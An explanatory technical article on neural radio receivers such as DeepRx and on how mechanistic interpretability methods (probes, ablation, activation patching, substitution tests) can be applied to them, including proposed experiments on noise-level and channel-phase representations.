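# Mechanistic interpretability of neural receivers and other signal-processing networks

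## Radio receivers and the networks that replace them

A neural receiver is a neural network that does most of the signal processing in a digital radio receiver. It takes the noisy signal from the antenna and outputs, for each transmitted bit, a number expressing how likely the bit is to be a 1. Conventional receivers compute these numbers with a chain of separate algorithms, each derived from a mathematical model of the radio path, and an engineer can say what every intermediate quantity means. A neural receiver learns its intermediate quantities in training, so their meanings are not known in advance. Mechanistic interpretability is the field of machine-learning research that tries to explain a network's behaviour through its internal computations. It developed mainly in work on language and image models, and researchers have since tried its methods on receivers, learned error-correcting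 codes and other networks that process signals.

Unlike language, radio gives interpretability researchers a theory of the task. Engineers have good algorithms for many of the jobs inside a receiver, and provably optimal ones for some, so researchers can check a proposed account of what a network computes against a known formula.

### One symbol through an OFDM link

When a phone sends a message to a base station, an error-correcting encoder first adds redundant bits so that the receiver can repair some errors. 5G uses a low-density parity-check (LDPC) code for this. The transmitter then uses the coded bits, a few at a time, to select complex numbers from a fixed set called a constellation. In 16-QAM, for example, four bits such as 1011 select one of 16 numbers. Each number represents the amplitude and phase of a radio wave at a given frequency, which together fix a point in a plane. In the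 5G version of 16-QAM, the first two bits choose the quadrant of the plane and the last two choose the position within it. The receiver can therefore recover the first two bits from the phase alone, but it also needs the amplitude to recover the last two.

Orthogonal frequency-division multiplexing (OFDM), the scheme behind 5G and Wi-Fi, lays such symbols out on a grid. One axis is frequency, cut into narrow subcarriers, and the other is time, cut into short slots. Honkala, Korpi and Huttunen (2020), in *DeepRx*, simulated a grid of 312 subcarriers, 15 kHz apart, and 14 time slots of about 71 microseconds each. One grid thus lasts about a millisecond and has 4,368 cells. An inverse Fourier transform turns the grid into a waveform, and the transmitter puts a copy of the end of each slot in front of it, as a guard against echoes of the slot before. At the far end the receiver strips the guard,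 applies a Fourier transform and obtains a grid of the same shape, with different numbers in it. In each cell

y = hx + n

where x is the symbol sent, y the value received, n the noise and h the channel, meaning the effect of the radio path on that cell. The channel is itself a complex number. If h has size 0.5 and a phase of 90 degrees, the symbol arrives at half its strength and a quarter turn away from where it started. A receiver that ignored h would read the wrong quadrant.

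The receiver must recover x from y, which requires an estimate of h. The transmitter therefore fills some cells with pilots, symbols whose values are available to the receiver in advance. Dividing the received pilot by the transmitted one gives h plus a little noise, which is the least-squares estimate of the channel at that cell. The receiver interpolates between these estimates to fill in the rest of the grid. Then it equalises, in the simplest case by dividing each received value by the estimated channel. *Cross-Site Transfer and Spatial Forgetting in OTA-Trained Neural Receivers* (Luostari, Korpi and colleagues, 2026) uses this chain as its baseline because every stage has a closed form and none depends on training data.

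Dividing y by h amplifies the noise when the channel is weak. With h = 0.1, it multiplies the noise by 10. The linear minimum mean-square error (LMMSE) equaliser, the usual classical choice, instead multiplies y by h̄/(|h|² + σ²), where h̄ is the complex conjugate of h and σ² is the noise variance. For h = 0.1 and σ² = 0.04, that factor is 2 rather than 10, so the symbol estimate is too small but much less noisy.

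The last step before the decoder is demapping, which turns each equalised symbol back into bits. A good demapper delivers soft bits, in the form of log-likelihood ratios (LLRs). The LLR is the log of the odds that a bit is 1 rather than 0, so its sign gives the decision and its size the confidence. The simplest constellation has two points, with a 1 sent as +1 and a 0 sent as −1. Take h and the noise as real numbers, the noise as Gaussian, and the two bit values as equally likely beforehand. The likelihood of receiving y is then proportional to exp(−(y − h)²/2σ²) for a 1 and to exp(−(y + h)²/2σ²) for a 0. In the log of their ratio the squared terms cancel, which leaves

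LLR = 2hy/σ²

With h = 1, y = 0.5 and σ² = 0.5, the LLR is 2, and the probability that the sender transmitted +1 is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. The same y is weaker evidence when the channel is weaker or the noise is stronger. If the channel is half as strong (h = 0.5), the LLR falls to 1 and the probability to 0.73. If instead the noise variance rises to 2, they fall to 0.5 and 0.62. A receiver that had the sign of h wrong in the first example would compute −2 and choose the wrong bit with the same confidence. Computing the LLR therefore requires the channel and the noise level as well as the received value, and an error in the channel affects the output differently from an error in the noise level.

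For each of the four bits in a 16-QAM symbol, the demapper finds the nearest constellation point that has a 0 in that position and the nearest that has a 1. It subtracts the second squared distance from the first and divides by the noise variance. Authors differ on which bit value goes in the numerator of the likelihood ratio. Honkala and colleagues even use opposite signs for their classical demapper and their network, so a reader who compares a network's output with a formula can easily get the sign wrong.

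The LLRs of the whole message then go to the LDPC decoder, which searches for a set of bits that satisfies all the code's parity checks. LLRs with larger magnitudes have more influence on this search, so an LLR with the wrong sign does more harm when its magnitude is large.

### Noise, echoes and motion

Three properties of a link largely determine how difficult reception is. The first is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is signal power divided by noise power. It is usually given in decibels, where 10 dB means a factor of ten and 3 dB means a factor of about two. The worked example above, with unit signal power and a noise variance of 0.5, has an SNR of about 3 dB.

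Delay spread measures how far apart in time the echoes of a signal arrive. A radio wave reaches the antenna along several paths, including reflections off walls and the ground, and the channel on each subcarrier is the sum of their contributions. Each path's delay shifts its phase by an amount that depends on the frequency, so paths that reinforce one another on one subcarrier can cancel on another. Two equally strong paths that differ by 30 metres arrive 100 nanoseconds apart, and their sum goes from a peak to a null over 5 MHz, slightly more than the width of the 312-subcarrier grid. If the paths arrive one microsecond apart, the pattern repeats about every 67 subcarriers, and pilots spaced for the 100-nanosecond case may be too sparse.

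Doppler spread makes the channel vary over time, much as delay spread makes it vary over frequency. Motion shifts the frequency of each path by an amount that depends on its direction of arrival, so the channel changes from slot to slot. At the 4 GHz carrier in the DeepRx simulations, a speed of 135 km/h gives a maximum shift of 500 Hz. This shift rotates the phase by half a turn in one millisecond, enough to invert the symbol. A classical receiver with pilots in a single time slot has to assume that the channel stays constant for the whole grid, which fails badly at this speed.

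Engineers score receivers by bit error rate (BER), the share of bits recovered wrongly, or by block error rate, the share of coded blocks that fail. BER can be measured before the decoder (uncoded) or after it (coded). An uncoded BER that looks high can be acceptable. In the setting of Luostari and colleagues, an uncoded BER of 10% corresponds to a block error rate of roughly 10% when half of the transmitted bits are redundancy. Many studies also include a genie-aided receiver, a benchmark that is given the true channel, which no real receiver has. This removes channel estimation error but changes nothing else, so the benchmark is a strict limit only for receivers built the same way, and a network can beat it.

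### DeepRx

DeepRx, which Honkala, Korpi and Huttunen built at Nokia Bell Labs, is the typical neural receiver and a common starting point for later designs. It replaces channel estimation, equalisation and demapping with one convolutional network, but keeps the Fourier transform before them and the LDPC decoder after them.

Its input is a stack of grids. The first part is the received grid, one copy per antenna, with data and pilots together. The second is a grid with the known pilot symbols in their places and zeros everywhere else, which gives the network the pilots' positions. The third is the raw channel estimate at the pilot cells, which Honkala and colleagues include because it makes training faster, although the network could compute it from the other two. Real and imaginary parts go in as separate layers, so two receive antennas give ten layers.

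The body of the network consists of 11 residual blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input and passes the sum on. Within a block, convolutions combine each cell with its neighbours in time and frequency in two steps. They first filter each feature map (one of the two-dimensional arrays that a layer outputs) over a 3 × 3 pattern of cells, then mix the maps at each cell. In the middle blocks, the cells in the pattern are spaced up to three slots and six subcarriers apart, so a single filter can span 7 slots by 13 subcarriers. This spacing lets information travel from a pilot to distant data while the grid keeps its full resolution. The number of feature maps rises from 64 to 256 and falls back to 64, and the network has about 1.2 million trainable parameters. Because the same filters run over the whole grid, the network also accepts grids larger than those it was trained on.

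A final layer outputs one LLR per bit for every cell. The network has eight outputs per cell, enough for constellations of up to 256 points. Because 5G's constellations are nested, the first two outputs indicate the quadrant in the same way for every constellation. For 16-QAM, the receiver discards the last four outputs.

Training treats reception as many binary classification problems, one per bit. The training data are simulated, so the correct bits are already known. The sigmoid function converts the network's output L into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᴸ) that the bit is 1. The loss for each bit is the binary cross-entropy, which is −log p if the bit was 1 and −log(1 − p) if it was 0. For example, an output of 2 gives a loss of 0.13 if the bit was 1 and 2.13 if it was 0. The average loss is smallest when p equals the true probability of a 1 given the input, so the outputs approximate LLRs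 even though the LLR formula is not built into the network.

The simulated links came from channel models published by 3GPP, the partnership that writes the standards for mobile networks. Honkala and colleagues generated data sets of 500,000 grids and drew the SNR, delay spread, Doppler shift and pilot layout at random. They trained on six channel models and tested on four others, so that the network could not succeed by memorising the quirks of one channel model. A typical training run took 30,000 steps of 80 grids each.

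Between 15 and 20 dB, without interference and with pilots in two time slots, the LMMSE receiver got 0.26% of bits wrong before decoding, the genie-aided receiver about 0.048% and DeepRx about 0.042%. With pilots in only one slot, the LMMSE receiver's error rate rose to 11%, while DeepRx's was 0.045%, level with the genie-aided receiver's. When the simulation added interference from a neighbouring cell, DeepRx beat the genie-aided receiver by 2 dB after decoding. This margin somewhat overstates DeepRx's advantage because, as the DeepRx paper points out, the genie-aided receiver had no means of suppressing interference, and classical receivers can have one.

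### Networks that replace less, and networks that replace more

Neural networks first replaced individual blocks of the receiver. *Ten Years of Deep Learning for Wireless Communications* (Ye, Li and Juang, 2026) describes early networks as approximating single functions whose roles in the system stayed fixed. A network might estimate the channel and pass the result to an ordinary equaliser, or it might take equalised symbols and compute LLRs with less computation than the exact rule requires. The surrounding blocks determine what the network's output means. A related approach, deep unfolding, turns the iterations of a known algorithm into the layers of a network and trains only selected parameters.

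Designs differ widely in how much of the receiver is trained. *On the Impact of Site-Specific Training for a Real-World 5G NR System* (Wiesmayr, Baytekin and colleagues, 2026) compares three designs on the same kind of 5G signal. The first is an unfolded classical receiver with 30 trainable parameters. The second places a network of about 2,500 parameters between two conventional equalisers, only to refine the channel estimate. The third is a full neural receiver similar to DeepRx, with about 440,000 parameters.

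The transmitter can also be trained jointly with the receiver. *End-to-End Deep Learning in Wireless Communication Systems* (Elfikky, Rezki and colleagues, 2026) surveys this approach, which treats transmitter, channel and receiver as one autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input after passing it through a bottleneck. Here the bottleneck is the noisy channel, and the transmitter learns its own constellation or code. NVIDIA's *Real-Time Neural Receivers Drive AI-RAN Innovation* gives an example without pilots, in which the learned constellation seems to carry the reference information within the data symbols. Such a link does not comply with 5G, and the analyst no longer has a textbook description of the transmitted signal. DeepRx and its successors, by contrast, receive standard waveforms, so a classical receiver can process exactly the same input.

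### Neural receivers in late 2026

Neural receivers have been tested outside simulation, but the published evidence still comes from testbeds, recorded signals and vendors' demonstrations. Speed was the first obstacle, because a base station has about a millisecond to run the network, which limits the network's size. NVIDIA says its design runs in less time than that on an A100 graphics processor. Baytekin, Wiesmayr and colleagues (2026), in *Site-Specific Finetuning of Neural Receivers with Real-World 5G NR Measurements*, timed a shallow version of the same design at 0.7 milliseconds and a deep version at 2.2 milliseconds on a newer chip.

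The same group ran one of the more careful tests on real signals. They recorded uplink transmissions from commercial phones on a 5G testbed at ETH Zurich and later ran the competing receivers on the recordings. Real signals come without labels, and the hardest cases are those the existing receiver failed to decode. Baytekin and colleagues recovered the bits of these failed transmissions from the phone's later, successful retransmissions. Further training on this local data cut block errors by more than half compared with the same network trained only on simulated channels. However, the shallow version, which is fast enough to be practical, roughly matched a strong classical receiver, and only the deep version beat it in every setting.

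A neural receiver's measured advantage depends heavily on the conventional receiver it is compared with. Luostari and colleagues tested a DeepRx variant outdoors at an industrial site and found that it needed 1.6 to 2.9 dB less SNR than the least-squares chain described above, a baseline that they chose for its simplicity and call weaker than LMMSE estimation. Wiesmayr and colleagues used a stronger conventional receiver, which combined LMMSE channel estimation, based on channel statistics estimated at the site, with repeated exchange of information between detector and decoder. It achieved the lowest error rate in their data. Classical algorithms given the same local knowledge can evidently achieve part of what a network gains from local training.

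Research groups report fairly consistent conditions under which neural receivers do better than classical ones. These include fast motion and, as the DeepRx results already suggested, sparse pilots and interference. *Computationally Efficient Neural Receiver via Axial Self-Attention* (Yellapragada, Kocharlakota and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations at 40 metres per second without a line of sight. The least-squares and LMMSE chain never got its block error rate down to 1 per cent, whereas the neural designs did, with only a few tenths of a decibel between them. Ericsson's *AI-powered receivers boost spectral efficiency in adverse radio conditions* adds low SNR at the edge of a cell. The company claims throughput gains of around 10 to 20 per cent in favourable scenarios, and up to 30 per cent in one simulation, but it also reports that well-engineered classical receivers run close to the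 ideal in most ordinary conditions. The second statement is perhaps the more informative, since Ericsson sells base stations.

Other vendors' figures are higher and harder to check. SoftBank (2025) announced an uplink throughput gain of about 30 per cent in real-time, over-the-air operation. Writing for NVIDIA, Velayutham (2026) reports in *How NVIDIA Open Source Tools Are Helping Researchers Build Next-Generation 6G Networks* that a SoftBank neural receiver serving a commercial phone outperformed a conventional one at all 15 tested settings, by roughly 60 per cent at best. These controlled tests used deliberate interference, a condition that favours neural receivers.

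The risk, however, is that the channel will be unlike the training data. *Learning During Detection* (Obeed and Jian, 2026) cites earlier work in which a neural receiver performed worse than the classical chain after such a shift. For a live test of November 2026, described in *Design and Over-the-Air Evaluation of a Digital Twin-Driven Site-Specific Neural Receiver*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) scanned a corridor, simulated radio propagation in the resulting 3D model and trained a receiver on the simulated channels. At a corner out of sight of the base station, this receiver delivered 16.2 megabits per second, compared with 4.1 for the classical receiver and 2.4 for a neural receiver trained on standard 3GPP channels. The standard-trained receiver was also slower than the classical one in direct line of sight, at 9.5 megabits per second compared with 15.5. At the farthest position it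 delivered nothing, while the classical receiver delivered 3.4 megabits per second. The test covered only one corridor, with a single antenna at each end, and the classical receiver was again the simple one. Still, it shows that a network that performs well on its training distribution can fail completely in a real corridor, and that its error rate in simulation does not predict this failure.

Such receivers may find a formal place in the sixth generation of mobile networks. *6G as It Is Actually Being Built* (Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the state of the 3GPP work at the end of June 2026. The study of the 6G radio interface should finish in June 2027, and the writing of binding radio specifications should run from March 2027 to December 2028, ahead of commercial launch around 2030. 6G retains the 5G form of OFDM, so the grid stays. 3GPP will standardise the functions that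 support AI models, such as data collection and performance monitoring, but not the models themselves. Ngo and colleagues note that this preserves vendors' freedom but makes validation across vendors harder.

A neural receiver that decodes an unchanged signal hardly needs a standard. *Toward AI-Native 6G Air Interface* (2026) makes this point about receivers in phones, where the base station need not know how the receiver works until the network starts sending fewer pilots because the receiver can manage with them. The paper treats that change as the step that requires new rules. *6G* (2026) lists networks that completely take over physical-layer functions as a topic of study to which no release has committed.

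### Why the inside is opaque

An engineer can inspect the output of each block in the classical chain. If the receiver fails, they can compare its channel estimate with a measured channel, check the noise figure, and find the block at fault. DeepRx has no separate blocks to check in this way, because its designers applied the training loss only to the final LLRs. The loss rewards LLRs that are correct and suitably confident, so no layer has to hold a channel estimate, an equalised symbol or a noise level. The network may contain these quantities, perhaps spread across dozens of feature maps, or it may just as well reach the bits without them. Honkala and colleagues use the words "channel estimation" and "equalisation" for their network, but caution that "determining exactly what happens inside a trained neural network is an open question".

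There is some reason to expect a neural receiver to work differently from the classical chain, which estimates the channel from pilots and then detects the data. Data symbols also carry information about the channel, because they can only be points of a known constellation, and a better channel estimate improves the detection of the data. Some classical receivers exploit this by alternating between the two tasks. A network that processes pilots and data together in every layer can do both at once. When Honkala and colleagues forced their network to do the two tasks separately, it lost most of its advantage.

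The difficulty remains even when the channel estimate is supervised. The corridor receiver of Chen and colleagues keeps 56 numbers for each cell of the grid and revises them over eight rounds. During training, one small output network reads bits from these numbers and another reads the channel, which is compared with the true channel from the simulator. The 56 numbers therefore contain enough information to recover the channel, but the bit output may not use it, because the channel readout feeds neither an equaliser nor the next round. In the 2,500-parameter design that Wiesmayr and colleagues tested, by contrast, the network's output goes straight into a conventional equaliser as the channel estimate, so its role is fixed by construction.

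DeepRx must also account for the noise level, since a correct LLR depends on σ², as the worked example showed. A classical receiver estimates σ² explicitly, but DeepRx does not receive it as an input. Yet across a wide range of SNR, the LDPC decoder performs as well with DeepRx's LLRs as with those of the genie-aided receiver, which would be hard to explain if their magnitudes did not depend on the noise. The network must therefore extract some quantity from the received grid that serves the same purpose as σ², but neither the architecture nor the loss indicates which layers do this.

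## What an explanation of a receiver must show, and how to test it

The claim that DeepRx estimates the noise level could mean several things, each of which needs different evidence. The weakest claim is that the activations of some layer contain enough information to work out σ². A stronger claim is that the output LLRs depend on this information, and a still stronger one is that the network combines it with the channel by a particular formula, such as LLR = 2hy/σ². The strongest claim is that the formula still describes the network on channels unlike those used to find it.

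| Claim | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| The activations contain a quantity | A probe predicts the quantity, and does so better than on suitable controls |
| The output depends on the quantity | Ablation or activation patching changes the output as expected |
| A stated algorithm reproduces the computation | The algorithm can stand in for part of the network, and its intermediate values match |
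| The account holds across channel conditions | The same tests succeed on channels that played no part in finding the account |

Researchers disagree about how far down this table an account must go to count as mechanistic. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, acknowledge in a footnote that the field does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". According to *Mechanistic?* (2024), the term first meant reverse engineering, the recovery of a program from its compiled form, but many authors now use it for any inspection of a model's internals. A probe is mechanistic in this looser sense but not in the original one, which requires a tested algorithm. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, argue that nobody can objectively verify or compare such explanations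 without a formal framework. For receivers, it is more useful to ask which of the four claims a study supports than whether the study is mechanistic.

### Reading a quantity from the activations

A probe is a separate model trained to predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations. To probe for the noise level, a researcher runs the receiver on thousands of simulated grids, saves one layer's activations, fits a regression to predict each grid's σ² from them, and measures its error on new grids. The regression is often linear, because a linear model can do little computation of its own. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) presents linear probes as largely descriptive tests of what information is present.

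When a probe predicts a physical quantity, it matters how that quantity is expressed. Phases of 359 degrees and 1 degree are almost the same, but their values are far apart when a linear probe predicts the angle, so it is better to predict the real and imaginary parts of h. Noise power varies by a factor of about 3,000 over a range of 35 dB, so a probe fitted in linear units will mostly fit the noisiest grids.

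A more serious difficulty is that the received grid already contains the noise level. A large enough probe could calculate it from the scatter of neighbouring pilots, so high accuracy at some layer may show only that the layer has not destroyed the information. Training the same probe on the raw input, and again on the activations of an untrained copy of the network, controls for this. Training it on shuffled labels tests whether it merely memorises its training set. *Interpreting Deep Neural Network-Based Receiver Under Varying Signal-To-Noise Ratios* (Tuononen, Korpi and Hautamäki, 2024) used a deep convolutional network to probe DeepRx for SNR, so its results especially need these comparisons.

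A baseline can greatly change how a probe's result is interpreted. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) applies linear probes to AION-1, a transformer for astronomical data. A probe for galaxy redshift explained 82% of the variance after the first block, but it already explained 72% at the embedding, before any block had run. The first block therefore added only ten percentage points. The study then confirmed the block's role by activation patching.

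Correlated quantities can also make a probe's results misleading. If a simulation raises the SNR by lowering the noise, the total received power falls too, from 2 at 0 dB to 1.1 at 10 dB for a signal of unit power. A probe that appears to decode the SNR could then be decoding the power instead. A simulator can remove this ambiguity by varying signal and noise separately, which isn't possible with a recording from a live network.

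### Changing the activations

To find out whether the output depends on a quantity, researchers have to change the activations that carry it. Ablation removes a component's contribution, most simply by setting it to zero. Activation patching overwrites some activations during a run with activations saved from a previous run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*).

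A component can match a known quantity and still have no measurable influence. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) reports such a case in a transformer trained on single-cell data. The study ranked attention heads, which move information between positions in the input, by how well they agreed with known relations between genes. Zeroing the top five did not change the model's score. Ablating part of a randomly chosen layer lowered the score by 0.005, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This small drop shows that the test could detect damage.

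Zero is rarely a neutral value in a receiver. A noise variance of zero means complete certainty, and a channel of zero means that no signal arrived. Some researchers replace an activation with its average instead of zero, but this hardly helps with the channel h, because its phase is uniformly random and activations proportional to h also average to zero. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) prefers values from another real input, citing the argument that both zeros and averages take a model too far from activations that could occur.

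The measured effect also depends on exactly where the intervention is made. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares zeroing a head before and after the layer that mixes the heads' outputs. The effects measured in the two places were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. The same problem arises in DeepRx, whose convolutions first filter the feature maps and then mix them. Zeroing a map between the two steps removes the output of one filter, while zeroing it after the mixing removes a blend of all of them. The ablation paper also requires the effect to exceed that of matched control components on held-out data, and the same rule applies unchanged to feature maps.

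Even a careful ablation can miss a dependence. If two groups of feature maps both carry the noise level, removing only one may not change the receiver's output. When an analysis does identify a real causal pathway, it may still overlook others that contribute to the same behaviour, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns.

### Putting a formula in place of the network

A substitution test replaces part of the network with a proposed formula and measures the change in error rate. Suppose three middle blocks seem to multiply each received value by the LMMSE factor h̄/(|h|² + σ²). The researcher computes this product directly, writes it into the activations that the next block takes as input, and runs the rest of the network. If the error rate barely changes, the formula can replace those blocks.

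That does not prove that the blocks work in the same way. In QPSK, which has one constellation point in each quadrant, dividing y by h and multiplying y by the LMMSE factor give symbols of different size but the same angle, so both lead to the same bits. We therefore cannot tell from the uncoded BER which of the two a network computes. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) documents the general problem in networks trained on modular addition, which wraps around as on a clock face. Some networks used an algorithm found in earlier research, others used a different one, and some ran several copies in parallel.

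Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, therefore test the intermediate steps as well as the output. They divide the network into consecutive components and require the explanation to be a program with the same number of steps. Two translations connect them. One, written α, turns activations into the program's variables, much as a probe does, and the other, γ, turns those variables back into activations. For inputs from a stated distribution, each of four conditions must hold with probability at least 1 − ε:

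- Prefix equivalence: after the first i components, the translated activations equal the program's variables after its first i steps.
- Component equivalence: step i of the program agrees with component i when it starts from variables read out of the network itself.
- Prefix replaceability: if the program runs the first i steps and the network finishes the job, the output stays the same.
- Component replaceability: if the program replaces only component i, the output stays the same.

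In a receiver, component equivalence would test a proposed equaliser on the network's own channel estimate. Prefix equivalence would start from the raw grid, so mistakes in the proposed channel estimator would also reach the equaliser. Both tests are necessary because small errors at each step can add up to a large one.

Palumbo and colleagues tried the axioms on a small transformer that judges whether a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five variables can be true. By their account, the first layer parses the formula into clauses, and 34 neurons in the second layer test it against different combinations of true and false. They wrote a detailed and a simple description of what these neurons do. The detailed description failed to match the neurons' on-off pattern on about 18% of formulas, and the simple one on about 31%. But when they replaced the network's own computation with each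 description, the detailed one changed the final answer on 1.3% of formulas and the simple one on 0.3%. A substitution test alone would therefore have favoured the simple description, even though it matches the neurons less well.

A flexible γ, the translation back into activations, can also make up for defects in an explanation. Palumbo and colleagues obtained the low figures above by writing amplified values into the active neurons. Without the amplification, the replacements changed 25% and 13.5% of the answers. A study of a receiver should therefore report how γ was chosen.

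The axioms require exact equality, which makes sense only for discrete values, and almost everything in a receiver before the final bit decisions is continuous. Palumbo and colleagues ran into this problem when checking an existing explanation of a network for modular addition, whose intermediate values are sines and cosines. When they counted values as equal if they had the same effect downstream, ε was 0.0003. When they instead rounded the second component's output to one decimal place, ε was 1, the worst possible result. For a receiver, measuring distance would be more natural than testing equality. One could report the squared error of a proposed channel estimate relative to the channel's power, or the extra SNR the altered receiver needs to reach the same error rate. Someone would still have to decide how much error is acceptable, but a loss in decibels has a practical meaning, unlike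 a rounding rule.

### Holding the account to new channels

According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an intervention shows whether a variable matters "on a specified distribution". The corridor test of Chen and colleagues showed that this condition is hard to meet in radio.

Testing an explanation on a new channel is different from testing the receiver there, because the explanation may hold where the receiver fails. Such cases are especially informative. Suppose the explanation is that a network averages its pilot estimates over 67 neighbouring subcarriers, spaced 15 kHz apart. If an echo arrives 100 nanoseconds after the main path, its phase relative to that path turns by only a tenth of a circle across this window, and the average retains 98% of the echo's strength. If the delay is one microsecond, the phase turns a full circle and the averaging cancels the echo. The explanation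 therefore predicts which part of the channel the receiver will miss, and anyone can check this without looking for a new explanation. If the network copes with the later echo, the explanation is wrong or incomplete, however well it did on the original channels.

### What changes from language models

Much interpretability work on language models relies on people being able to read the input. If the passages that most strongly activate a component all mention Paris, a researcher can form a hypothesis about what the component detects. A DeepRx grid consists of 4,368 complex numbers, and the grids that most strongly activate a feature map look like noise to a person. This weakens every method that depends on labelling examples, including sparse autoencoders. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) also notes that sparse autoencoder dictionaries do not provide a unique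 decomposition of the activations. In *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer*, a survey of the wireless field, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2026) ask for explanations in terms such as channel statistics and modulation patterns, because attribution to single pixels or tokens has no useful counterpart here.

Continuous variables also need different experiments. Whether a component responds to Paris is a yes-or-no question, but a channel estimate can be slightly wrong in magnitude, phase or both. It is therefore better to patch in a series of values and compare the output with a predicted curve. This takes more work, but a wrong explanation is unlikely to match the whole curve by chance.

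Simulation makes up for much of this. A simulator supplies the true channel, the noise in every cell and the transmitted bits, and can repeat a transmission with only one of these changed. Real recordings provide less information. The ETH Zurich group got its missing bits from retransmissions, but could not determine the true channel from them.

The classical receiver supplies a hypothesis about which roles a neural receiver's components might fill. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes between looking for the roles of given components and looking for the components that fill given roles. The second approach is attractive when textbooks already list the roles, as they do for classical receivers.

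This advantage brings a risk of bias, because a researcher who looks only for the textbook algorithm may accept a rough match. *The Clock and the Pizza* is a reason not to assume that a network has found the familiar solution. DeepRx performs worse when it is forced to separate channel estimation from detection, which is already evidence against a complete match with the textbook algorithm.

### Two predictions for a neural receiver

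The predicted outcomes of the next two experiments follow from the formulas in this section and the last. They are not published results.

One test concerns the noise level. Take the constellation with the points +1 and −1, a channel of h = 1 and a signal of unit power, so that σ² is 1 at 0 dB and 0.1 at 10 dB. The researcher saves the activations that seem to represent the SNR during a 10 dB run and writes them into a 0 dB run, leaving the received values unchanged. If the network uses these activations as σ² in 2hy/σ², every LLR should grow tenfold. A received value of 0.5 would then give an LLR of 10 instead of 1. If noise has pushed a transmitted +1 to −0.3, the LLR would go from −0.6 to −6, and the receiver would make the same mistake with much more confidence. No bit should flip, because σ² is always positive and so can't change the sign of an LLR. Patching in the opposite direction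 should divide every LLR by ten.

This agrees with *Deep MIMO Detection* (2017), an early study of neural detectors for links with several antennas, which remarks that optimal detection does not require the noise variance. A probe cannot test this prediction, since it would read 0 dB in one run and 10 dB in the other even if the difference had no effect on the LLRs. The uncoded BER would not show the change either, and some simplified LDPC decoders give the same result when all LLRs grow by the same factor. The experimenter therefore has to measure the LLRs directly.

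In a full receiver, the patch might alter the channel estimate and thereby change a few weak decisions, because LMMSE channel estimation smooths the pilots by an amount that depends on the noise variance. For 16-QAM, the tenfold scaling is exact only under the nearest-point demapper described earlier. The patch might also carry over more than the SNR. This is easy to detect if the two runs use different random bits, because the flipped bits will tend to match those of the run that supplied the activations.

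Another problem is that a noisy grid combined with activations for a clean one never occurs in training. Smaller steps reduce the mismatch. For example, a change from 0 to 3 dB should double the LLRs. Some receivers take the noise variance as an input, including Obeed and Jian's design and the tutorial receiver in Sionna, NVIDIA's simulation library. This allows an easier first check, in which the researcher changes only that input and sees whether the LLRs scale as predicted before searching for the responsible layers.

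The other experiment tests how the receiver uses the phase of the channel. It uses QPSK pilots and data, multiplies every received pilot by the imaginary unit i, which rotates it by 90 degrees, and leaves the data cells unchanged. The least-squares channel estimate becomes ih. Dividing y = hx by ih gives −ix, so every decision should move by one quadrant, in the direction opposite to the pilots' rotation. Neighbouring quadrants in 5G's QPSK differ in one bit, so exactly one of the two bits in each symbol flips and the BER rises from near zero to 50%. A broken network that guessed at random would have the same BER, but here the LLR magnitudes only swap places within each pair.

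Unlike most ablations, this change leaves the input plausible. Since hx equals (ih)(−ix), and −ix is again a QPSK point, the altered grid is what would have arrived if the transmitter had sent −ix over the channel ih. Channel phases are uniformly random and the noise has the same distribution in every direction, so the altered grid is as probable as the original. The rotated symbols are the correct answer for the altered grid, so every accurate receiver must pass this test, whatever its algorithm.

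The experiment is still useful because it provides two plausible runs that differ only in their phase reference. A researcher can patch activations from the rotated run into the original one, layer by layer. In early layers, patching only the pilot cells should rotate all the decisions. Once the network has passed the phase reference to the data cells, patching the pilot cells should have no effect, and patching the data cells should rotate the decisions. The layers where this change happens are the ones that apply the pilots' information to the data.

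Rotating the pilots by a smaller angle can distinguish between algorithms. If the pilots turn by 20 degrees, a receiver that estimates the channel from the pilots alone moves a QPSK point from 45 degrees to 25. The bit decisions stay the same, but one of the two LLRs grows by 28% and the other shrinks by 40%. A network that also uses the known shape of the constellation should correct part of the error, leaving the two LLRs closer to equal. The drawback is that such an input does not occur in training, because its pilots and data imply different channel phases.

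The researcher must also check what else depends on the pilots. In DeepRx, the researcher must rotate the raw channel estimate in the input along with the received pilots and leave the grid of known pilots unchanged. The Sionna tutorial receiver has no input for known pilots. *Fixed pilot sequences can overstate the gains of learned MIMO-OFDM receivers* (2026) explains that this receiver relies on the pilots being the same as in training. It therefore cannot distinguish a quarter turn in the channel from a transmitter that has switched to rotated pilots, and it would misread every data symbol if the transmitter had switched.

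### What exists for receivers

Six searches of the preprint server arXiv found no activation patching or circuit analysis (tracing a computation through connected components) of a neural receiver, channel estimator or detector, though such work may be published elsewhere. The searches did find probes, methods that trace bit errors to training examples, and studies of which inputs matter. For example, *Explainable AI for Enhancing Efficiency of DL-based Channel Estimation* (2024) adds noise to individual input subcarriers and measures how much accuracy falls. This tests the causal effect of the inputs but not of the network's internal components.

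Ngorima, Helberg and Davel (2026), in *REACH*, analyse 1,280 convolutional filters in a network that estimates channels for links between vehicles. They score each filter by multiplying its activations by the gradient of the output's total power with respect to them, ignoring signs. The score approximates the effect of removing the filter, but only to first order. They call 305 filters universal because these rank in the top quarter on all six simulated channel models, and 232 redundant because their scores are consistently low. The scores were almost the same across all six models (r of at least 0.993), although three of the models were not used in training. Ngorima and colleagues offer this shared ranking as an explanation of why the estimator generalises.

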